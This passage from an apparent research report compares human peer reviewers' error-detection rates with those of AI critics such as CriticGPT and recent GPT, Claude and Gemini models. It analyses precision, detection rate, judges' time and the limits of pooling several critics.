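| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

Most of the small rise between the first two papers came from weaker reviewers dropping out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

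Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, where the researchers did not really leave group assignment to chance, so the groups may have differed from the start. In each of the three papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about the study's context as especially easy to miss.

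Reviewers were better at judging the first paper than at finding its errors. About two thirds recommended rejecting it, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right decision for such poor work. One reason is that the paper had nine major errors, and noticing any one of them could make a reviewer suspicious. If each error had an independent 29% chance of being found, only about 5% of reviewers would miss all nine, whereas 71% would miss the error in a paper that had only one.

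### Three other tests

The *BMJ* had run a smaller test some years before. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, they commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reported in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

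Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) made up an entire paper for *Who reviews the reviewers?* It described a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and contained ten major and thirteen minor errors. The journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to its reviewers, and 203 of them returned a report. They found about a third of the major errors on average, but the share varied with what they recommended:

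| Recommendation | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 39.1% | 25.2% |

The paper's results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers failed to notice.

The figure was far lower in a machine learning test. Only one of 79 human reviews at a major conference identified an inserted flaw, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Makkuni (2025) describes the test in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a report of a talk by the computer scientist whose team ran it. The team planted a blatant error in one paper, a less obvious one in another, and an extremely subtle one in a third. Of the reviewers of the paper with the blatant error, 54 did not comment on the part containing it, 19 thought that part was sound, and one said it looked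 "really fishy". Makkuni does not account for the other five of the 79 reviewers.

One in 79 is 1.3%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 7%. But this is the rate for a single error, while the medical trials' averages each cover eight to ten major errors. Some of those were much easier to find than others, so the averages may well include errors that almost nobody caught.

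### Planted errors and natural ones

A detection rate depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find, and no level of difficulty is obviously the right one. Paul Litvak, who built the benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, had to replace the first set of errors because they were so basic that AI models caught them easily. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system found more errors as the errors went from subtle to blatant.

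Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If reviewers are good at finding rare errors and bad at finding common ones, an even spread overstates the share of errors they would find in practice.

The *BMJ* papers were also much worse than those the journal would normally send out for review. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and searched harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues did not think such effects were large enough to invalidate their conclusions.

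Natural errors avoid some of these problems. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to look for discrepancies, or statements that could not all be true, in the tables and figures of a published heart study. In one table, a measure of oxygen use went from 1,546 to 1,539, a fall of 7, but the reported change was −29.3. The average participant missed 95.3% of the 39 discrepancies. Most participants (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the most commonly found one.

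This is much worse than the results with planted errors, but the comparison is not fair, because half of the participants were medical students, the typical participant spent 20 minutes on the task, and many of the discrepancies could be found only by doing some arithmetic. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) provides a closer comparison. It cites a study of randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. Neither result suggests that reviewers do much better with natural errors than with planted ones.

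Natural errors also have a drawback, because nobody has a complete list of them. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies before they began, and their participants found two more. The problem is worse when researchers see only the errors that reviewers missed. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. This shows that reviewers miss invented citations but not how often, because they may have caught many more in papers that the conference rejected.

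### Why reviewers miss so much

One explanation is that reviewers stop looking once they have seen enough to judge the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had received the earlier *BMJ* test paper without knowing it was a test, and replied with three fatal flaws and an offer to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked, so any other errors Greenhalgh could have found counted as missed. Greenhalgh also objected that the journal treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement.

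Early stopping cannot explain most of the missed errors, although Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early too. Reviewers who recommended accepting the migraine paper found the fewest errors in it, even though they had found nothing fatal and so had no such reason to stop. Most reviewers in the earlier *BMJ* test, unlike Greenhalgh, knew they were taking part in a study. This gave them more reason to be thorough, but they still averaged about two weaknesses out of eight.

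Stopping early does less harm in critique-assisted evaluation, at least when the judge only has to pass or fail an output, because one confirmed fatal flaw is enough to fail it. It would do more harm if a developer used the judge's comments as a complete list of what to fix.

Lack of time is a more likely cause, and Makkuni's report of Shah's talk largely attributes the poor result in machine learning to time pressure. How much extra time would help is unclear. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), and still missed about 70% of the major errors. In the study by Cole and colleagues, people who spent longer found more discrepancies, but the correlation was only 0.22. Some of that correlation may reflect that conscientious people take longer.

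A judge with an AI critic will still be short of time. The critic saves the judge some time searching for errors, but each criticism takes time to check, and a long list of mistaken ones could use up all the time saved. Judges may also have much less time than reviewers. Those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three to ten minutes per answer.

Expertise also makes some difference. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failings in academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and had found the errors independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. About half of the variance therefore reflects something other than luck, such as differences in knowledge or effort. Experience as an author seems to predict performance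 poorly, since its correlation with discrepancies found was only 0.13 in the study by Cole and colleagues. Participants who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

A critic can partly make up for a judge's lack of expertise by showing where to look, but the judge still has to understand the objection. Someone who doesn't know why biased randomisation matters may dismiss a correct criticism of it.

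Trust in well-known authors explains little of why reviewers miss errors. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers, and it made no difference to how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who could see the names were, if anything, more likely to recommend rejection. Reviewers may still miss errors because they assume a professional-looking paper is probably sound. Hiding the names doesn't remove that assumption, and a judge reading a fluent, confident AI output may make it too. Reviewers also find fewer errors in a paper with a positive result, as EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes.

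Reviewers also judge several criteria at once, and *FLAWS* (2025) cites evidence that this can make each judgment worse. Asking a judge only whether an output is correct should reduce this problem, but it would not ensure a careful search. Cole and colleagues gave their participants a single task, and only 30% reported looking for discrepancies in both main tables.

### What an unaided judge will miss

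Most of these causes are limitations of human readers, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many errors an AI critic will miss. But the judge is also human, so we should expect a judge without a critic to miss most of the serious flaws in a long technical output. This is an inference from how people review scientific papers, and no trial described here tested it directly. It applies less to short outputs. In the study by Jain and colleagues, online participants checked single sentences and were right about three times in four.

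If the forecast is correct, critics have a lot of room to help. How much they actually help depends on three rates:

share of flaws found with a critic = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *c* × *a*

Here *d* is the share of flaws that the judge finds alone, *c* is the share of the remaining flaws that the critic reports, and *a* is the share of those correct reports that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge finds 30% alone, the critic reports 60% of the rest, and the judge accepts 80% of those reports. The judge then identifies about 64% of the flaws. A judge who found 90% alone would reach only 95% with the same critic. The formula leaves out any harm the critic does, for instance by distracting the judge from flaws that the judge would otherwise have found.

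The early OpenAI trial fits this forecast. Judges who saw critiques found 50% more flaws than unaided judges, so the unaided judges can have found at most two thirds of the flaws.

A low detection rate also means that a judge's silence is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an output contains a particular flaw, and the judge reads it and doesn't mention the flaw. If the judge never reports flaws that aren't there, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the flaw is present anyway:

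| Judge's detection rate for this flaw | Chance that the flaw is there after the judge says nothing |
|---|---|
| 1.3%, as in the machine learning test | 49.7% |
| 30%, roughly as in the *BMJ* trial | 41% |
| 90% | 9% |

At a detection rate of 30%, an expert reading for an hour or two and reporting no flaw lowers the probability that one exists by only nine percentage points. If the judge sometimes reports flaws that don't exist, the lack of a report is even weaker evidence that there are none.

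Verdicts on AI outputs may also be worse than those in the *BMJ* trial. Good models rarely produce work with nine major errors, so a judge may get only one chance to notice that something is wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 outputs contain one serious flaw each and the judge detects 30% of these flaws. The judge will reject about 6 outputs and approve 94, of which 14 are flawed. A developer who relied on the rejection rate would estimate that 6% of outputs are flawed, when the true figure is 20%.

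The developer can correct for this by mixing in some outputs with known flaws. If the judge catches 30% of these planted flaws, dividing 6% by 0.3 gives the true figure of 20%. The correction works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the natural ones. If they are easier, the developer will still underestimate how many flawed outputs the judge has approved.

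## How many flaws AI critics find, and how often they are wrong

To help a judge who overlooks flaws, a critic must find those flaws, and most of the flaws it reports must be real. OpenAI ran two early experiments that measured both. The models used are long out of date, but the experiments compared people working with and without a critic, which many newer studies do not.

### Two early experiments

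In the 2022 trial by Saunders and colleagues, people read a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find, with no time limit. In half the cases, they also saw up to eight model-written criticisms and could adopt any with a click.

Some of the 50% gain in flaws found might have come from people accepting false criticisms. To test this, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and record what it was. The same writers later checked whether readers had found the flaw and whether each of the readers' criticisms was valid.

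| | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

So the critic helped people find more real flaws, not just list more criticisms. Readers alone missed 73% of the hidden flaws, and the critic helped them find about a quarter of those (18 ÷ 73), so more than half of the hidden flaws still went unfound. False criticisms also rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because readers listed more criticisms and about the same share was false.

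In the second experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings. Because the raters knew where the bug was, CriticGPT had less chance of earning high ratings through persuasion alone.

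Other contractors reviewed the same kind of code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent 50 minutes on each item. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

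The researchers also tested human-AI teams by giving contractors CriticGPT's critiques to edit. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. The edited critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the purely human ones. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false criticisms.

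CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read its critique gave a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no critique did so for 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to.

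In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either. An early critic as large as GPT-4 made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because they generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, but had the critic write only one critique of each. This was the only one of these tests to score people's verdicts against a known right answer, so the critics' success at finding bugs does not guarantee better verdicts.

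### Precision, detection rate and the judge's time

McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the inserted bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. A critic's detection rate therefore says little without its precision. Researchers often combine the two into one number, called *F1*:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

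F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which stays close to the lower of the two. A critic that finds one flaw in fifty and is never wrong has a precision of 1.00 and a detection rate of 0.02. The ordinary average of these is 0.51, but F1 is 0.04.

Suppose a model writes a report with ten real flaws, and a developer has a choice of two critics:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
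| Criticisms | 6 | 15 |
| Correct criticisms | 5 | 8 |
| Precision | 83% | 53% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Time to check every criticism | 21 minutes | 66 minutes |

The last row is based on the assumption that a judge needs three minutes to confirm a real flaw and six to dismiss a false one. Dismissing can take longer because a judge who can't see the problem has to keep looking to be sure it isn't there.

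Critic B finds more flaws and has a slightly higher F1, but checking its criticisms takes three times as long. A judge who has only half an hour and reads them in random order could check about seven of Critic B's criticisms, of which between three and four would be correct on average. In the same time, the judge could check all of Critic A's and confirm five real flaws. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights precision and detection equally and ignores time.

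Precision also depends on the quality of the outputs. Suppose a critic finds 70% of all flaws and adds two false criticisms to every output. If a model makes four flaws per output, the critic's precision is 58%. If a better model makes 0.4 flaws per output, the same critic's precision falls to 12%. A critic should therefore become more tiresome to use as models improve, unless it learns to give no criticism when it finds no flaws. The critic in the 2022 trial had to write a criticism even when the summary was perfect.

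### What specialists thought of AI criticisms

Expert ratings can measure precision, which planted errors can't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. Most of the papers came from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from AI agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could search the web and read supplementary files and submitted code, but could make at most five criticisms per paper.

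The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They named the best and worst human reviewers for each paper, and the study compared the AI reviewers with both.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
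|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism counted as good on all three criteria if it was correct, received the top significance score and came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2 did significantly better by this measure than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer. But about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human's.

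The final column favours short lists. A critic limited to five criticisms has to leave out the trivial ones, whereas human reviewers had no limit and wrote many more. Of the scientists' 1,139 ratings of the best human reviewers, 544 were good on all three measures, compared with 259 of 442 for GPT-5.2. The best humans therefore made about twice as many good criticisms, but mixed them with far more weak ones. A judge with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's review, though an author who wants to fix everything might prefer the human one.

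About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that were absent from the human reviews, and 82% of those criticisms were correct. The scientists often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One scientist admitted to rarely looking at the code because it takes so long.

They also described 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper.

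In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for that correction. The researchers think this happens when an agent reads several long files and loses details because it has to summarise them to save space.

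Any judge willing to search the paper can find the equation, although it takes time. But a judge needs to know particle physics to tell that the demand for more detail is unreasonable, and one without that background may well accept the demand.

### Can an AI grade the critics?

Because expert ratings are expensive, the same researchers built an automated benchmark from 78 papers. An AI grader decides which of a critic's criticisms are good on all three measures, and precision is the share that are. The benchmark has no complete list of real flaws, so it replaces the detection rate with the share of good human criticisms that the critic also makes. Finding a flaw that the human reviewers overlooked does not raise that share.

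| Model | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Good human criticisms matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 criticisms | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 0.59 |

With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, even though a much larger share of its criticisms fall short. Raising the limit for GPT-5.4 let it match many more human criticisms with no loss of precision. So longer lists don't always contain a larger share of bad criticisms, at least while they're still fairly short.

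These precision figures may be too high, however. The AI grader gave GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, whereas the scientists considered only 60.0% of its criticisms good on all three measures. The two figures were close for Gemini 3.0 Pro, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The grader may be more lenient towards some models than others, which would make the ranking unreliable too.

### AI reviews at a large conference

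*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports a pilot in which the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Producing them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The system ran GPT-5 on each paper in five stages:

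1. The "story" stage examined the paper's problem and main contribution, and whether the evidence supported them.
2. The presentation stage looked at clarity and organisation.
3. The evaluations stage checked the experiments, comparisons and statistics, and could run code.
4. The correctness stage checked equations, proofs, algorithms and tables, and could also run code.
5. The significance stage searched the web for related published work.

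The model then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.

To test this design, the organisers planted 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference and compared the system with a single request to GPT-5 for a review:

| Type of flaw | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
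| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stages helped with every type of flaw, but flaws of significance remained the hardest to find. The stage devoted to them found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the system left some out. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable. Two people inspected a sample of 35 planted flaws and agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer should raise, including three of the seven flaws of significance.

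In the survey after the reviews, authors and committee members rated statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. But respondents also rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to make technical errors (by 0.22). In written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

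People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors whose papers did badly are harsher about every review they receive, the overall averages make human reviews look worse than they are. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members.

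Of the committee respondents, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. The new concerns may have been too minor to matter or may have supported a view the reviewer already held, or reviewers may have ignored good criticisms. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a critic can find things people miss without changing many of their evaluations.

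### Newer models and planted errors

Several benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors. It used GPT-5.5 and read each paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. GPT-5.5 also did best in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, where it found 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers.

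*Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors. The best system on the astrophysics papers combined several models with tools for checking calculations and citations, and found 70.6% of the planted errors. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1%.

These figures are more than double those for reviewers in the medical trials. But no human reviewers took the same tests, and AI models planted the errors in two of these three benchmarks. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, models may be especially good at spotting the kinds of mistakes that other models invent.

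Results also vary widely with the model and its instructions. When *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A much longer set of instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic will match the best published rate, and would have to test the model and instructions they plan to use.

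Some kinds of error remain hard to find:

- **Small changes to formulas.** The best system of Nguyen and colleagues found 85% of errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of edits such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript.
- **Misrepresented citations.** In astrophysics, one system had to fetch and read the cited papers, and it found 47% of these errors. No other system exceeded 27%. One coding agent could have fetched the papers but never did so.
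- **Omissions.** Seven of the 100 errors in the psychology papers escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one case, the missing text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, without which they might have been hiding unfavourable results.

Omissions are easier to find when the critic has something to compare the output with. Most of the criticisms in the 2022 summary trial were about missing content, but that critic could compare the summary with the original passage. A critic of an AI-written research report has no such passage, so finding omissions requires knowledge of what a good report would have included.

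To measure precision, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* ran the same systems on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were judged clearly false. The rate for objections to mathematics was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, while the rate for objections to general issues was 3%. The overall rate is not comparable to the 14% to 18% of AI criticisms that scientists rejected in the *Nature*-family study. AI graders made most of the decisions in the newer study and put doubtful cases in a separate category, while the scientists also rejected criticisms for being unclear.

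The psychology benchmark did not measure precision, but it did count comments:

| Model | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |

GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but made 285 more comments, or 15 for every extra error. Some of these comments probably identify genuine faults in the original papers, but a judge would still have to check them. At two minutes per comment, checking a single paper would take about 100 minutes for GPT-5.5's comments and 45 for Claude's. More comments also don't guarantee that a model finds more errors. In the second row, GPT-5.5 without reasoning found fewer errors despite making many more comments.

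Nguyen and colleagues put a reviewing tool based on Claude Opus 4.6 online and collected votes on its comments. Users liked 407 and disliked 283. An AI grader attributed 39% of the dislikes to false criticisms, 17% to trivial ones and 15% to unreasonable requests for detail. It classified another 22% as correct comments that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes may not be representative.

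### Where the forecast from human reviewers fails

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about 70% of the major errors, but the best recent AI critics miss a smaller share. The CriticGPT experiment is still the most direct evidence because people and models looked for the same bugs. In the *Nature*-family study, specialists found AI criticisms of real papers about as useful as those of good human reviewers, but less often correct.

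People may miss errors mainly because they lack time, patience or knowledge. A model can read all the code and recalculate every figure in a table. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors in astrophysics papers when it could only read the papers, and 91% when it could also run calculations.

But two small specialised models tested on the same benchmark each found less than 3% of the errors, even though one had been trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews. Their small size may explain this, but the result shows that training on a large number of human reviews is not enough to make a good critic.

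### Where it holds

The forecast is more accurate about importance. Human reviewers disagree about how much a weakness should count, largely because this is hard to judge, so we should expect AI critics to have the same difficulty. The complaints about field norms in the *Nature*-family study and about minor issues at AAAI-26 fit this. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted human and AI comments on conference papers. People had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole.

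Automated scores may be even less dependable than automated criticisms. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered 133 accepted papers about AI and language processing. Some changes undermined a paper's soundness and others were superficial, but the automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of change.

Two findings point the other way. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of papers, using citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores as rough guides to quality, and GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of the pairs. But these pairs set some of the best papers against some of the worst, and a critic can tell such papers apart by counting faults without knowing which of them matter. The second finding is harder to discount. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study rated the AI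 reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewer.

The limit of five criticisms probably explains much of that result. When critics have to choose, they seem able to pick important subjects, but they still exaggerate how serious a particular fault is by the standards of the field. Without a limit, they add many minor points. If this explanation is right, a judge should trust a critic's claim that a flaw exists more than its claim that the flaw is serious. Developers could also tell the critic in advance which errors would make an output unacceptable. This is much easier for a wrong date in a summary than for flaws in a research proposal.

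## What adding more critics can and cannot fix

Running an AI critic again costs little, so if one critic misses flaws, an obvious remedy is to use several. Journals and funders already use several human reviewers because one reviewer's opinion is a poor guide to a submission's quality. How well this works depends on whether the extra reviewers make different mistakes from the first.

### Averaging scores

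The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* scores:

reliability of the average = *k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of a single score, such as the ICC for one reviewer. Averaging *k* reviewers' scores does not change the differences between works, but it divides the variance of the reviewers' individual errors by *k*, because some reviewers are too generous and others too harsh, so their errors partly cancel.

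Bornmann and colleagues found a mean ICC of 0.34 for journal reviews. At that level, the average rating from three reviewers has a reliability of (3 × 0.34) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61. This rises to 0.72 with five reviewers and 0.84 with ten. Averaging also helps grant panels. In the Norwegian data, Hesselberg and colleagues report a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65 for applications' mean scores, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 for single reviews.

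If single reviews are very unreliable, a panel needs many reviewers to be reliable. Forscher and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three NIH reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for one. A panel would need 28 such reviewers to reach 0.7.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so knowing that one reviewer scored a paper too high does not help predict the next reviewer's score. Shared errors and real differences in quality both make reviewers agree, so the formula treats shared errors as real differences in quality.

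### A bias that all the critics share

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose several AI critics score the same reports, and each score has three parts:

score = true quality + shared bias + private noise

The shared bias is the same for every critic but differs from one report to the next. For example, all the critics might overrate reports written in a confident style. The private noise differs between critics. Let the three parts be unrelated to each other, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. Averaging *k* critics shrinks only the noise, so the correlation between the average score and true quality is

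1 ÷ √(1 + 0.5 + 1.5/*k*)

| Critics | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality if there were no shared bias to explain the agreement | Actual correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The third column is the square root of the reliability, which would equal the scores' correlation with quality if critics agreed only because they all detect quality. With enough critics, a researcher who assumed this would believe the scores were perfect, although their correlation with quality can never exceed 0.82.

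The variances are invented, and real critics may share more or less bias. A developer can't measure that shared bias from the scores alone and also needs some outputs whose quality is already known.

### Pooling criticisms

A judge who reads a list of criticisms doesn't need an average. One critic has to find each flaw, and it doesn't matter which. If each critic finds a flaw with probability *p*, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one of *k* critics finds it is

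1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found 28.7% of the major errors in the first paper. By this formula, three of them would together find 64%.

That is too optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a third of the errors are easy, with a 60% chance of being found, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. One reviewer still finds 28.7% on average, but larger groups do worse than the formula predicts:

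| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | A third easy, the rest hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% |

The extra reviewers in this example spend much of their effort finding the easy errors again, even though the reviewers don't influence each other or share any habits of thought.

Real critics fall short of the formula in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same reviewing system, and each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If the models had found errors independently, all six would have missed only 0.7% of them, but they all missed 16.7%. Pooling still helped, since the six models together found 83.3%, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one.

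Running the same model again may help much less than adding different ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, the best system found 71 of 100 errors and all the systems together found 93, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. The benchmark did not explore settings that make a model's answers vary more, which might have helped.

The larger pool also gave the judge far more to read. The eleven systems on the benchmark's leaderboard wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, while the best system alone wrote 512. The pool added about 142 comments for each additional error found, though merging duplicates would lower that number.

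False alarms can accumulate as well. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors check 110 defective and 150 correct short computer programs. The main auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. Over eight readings it flagged 30.0% of them, about half of what independent readings would have achieved, and also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised the share flagged to 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

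The three families missed 57 of the defective programs. Two AI raters later judged that for 44 of these, the written specification did not settle what the program should do. If the raters were right, the auditors could not have known that those 44 programs were wrong, and neither could additional auditors of any kind.

A developer might try to remove false alarms by showing the judge only the criticisms that at least two critics make. That can cancel the benefit of adding critics to catch more flaws. If three critics each have an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, at least one finds it 87.5% of the time, but two or more find it only 50% of the time, the same rate as a single critic.

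Discarding criticisms that only one critic makes may not improve precision much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI criticisms were correct 82% of the time when no human reviewer had made them and 84% of the time when a human had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Do AI critics make the same points?

The same study compared individual criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI model classified the pairs after the researchers checked it against pairs they had labelled by hand. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% from two human reviewers.

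Part of this gap comes from the limit of five criticisms per AI review. If two reviewers share two points, they match on 2 of 25 pairs (8%) when each lists five criticisms, but on 2 of 81 pairs (2.5%) when each lists nine. Length does not seem to explain the whole gap, though, because the AI reviews also had a higher number of matches. They averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine, so the percentages correspond to between three and four matching pairs for two AI reviews, and between two and three for two human reviews.

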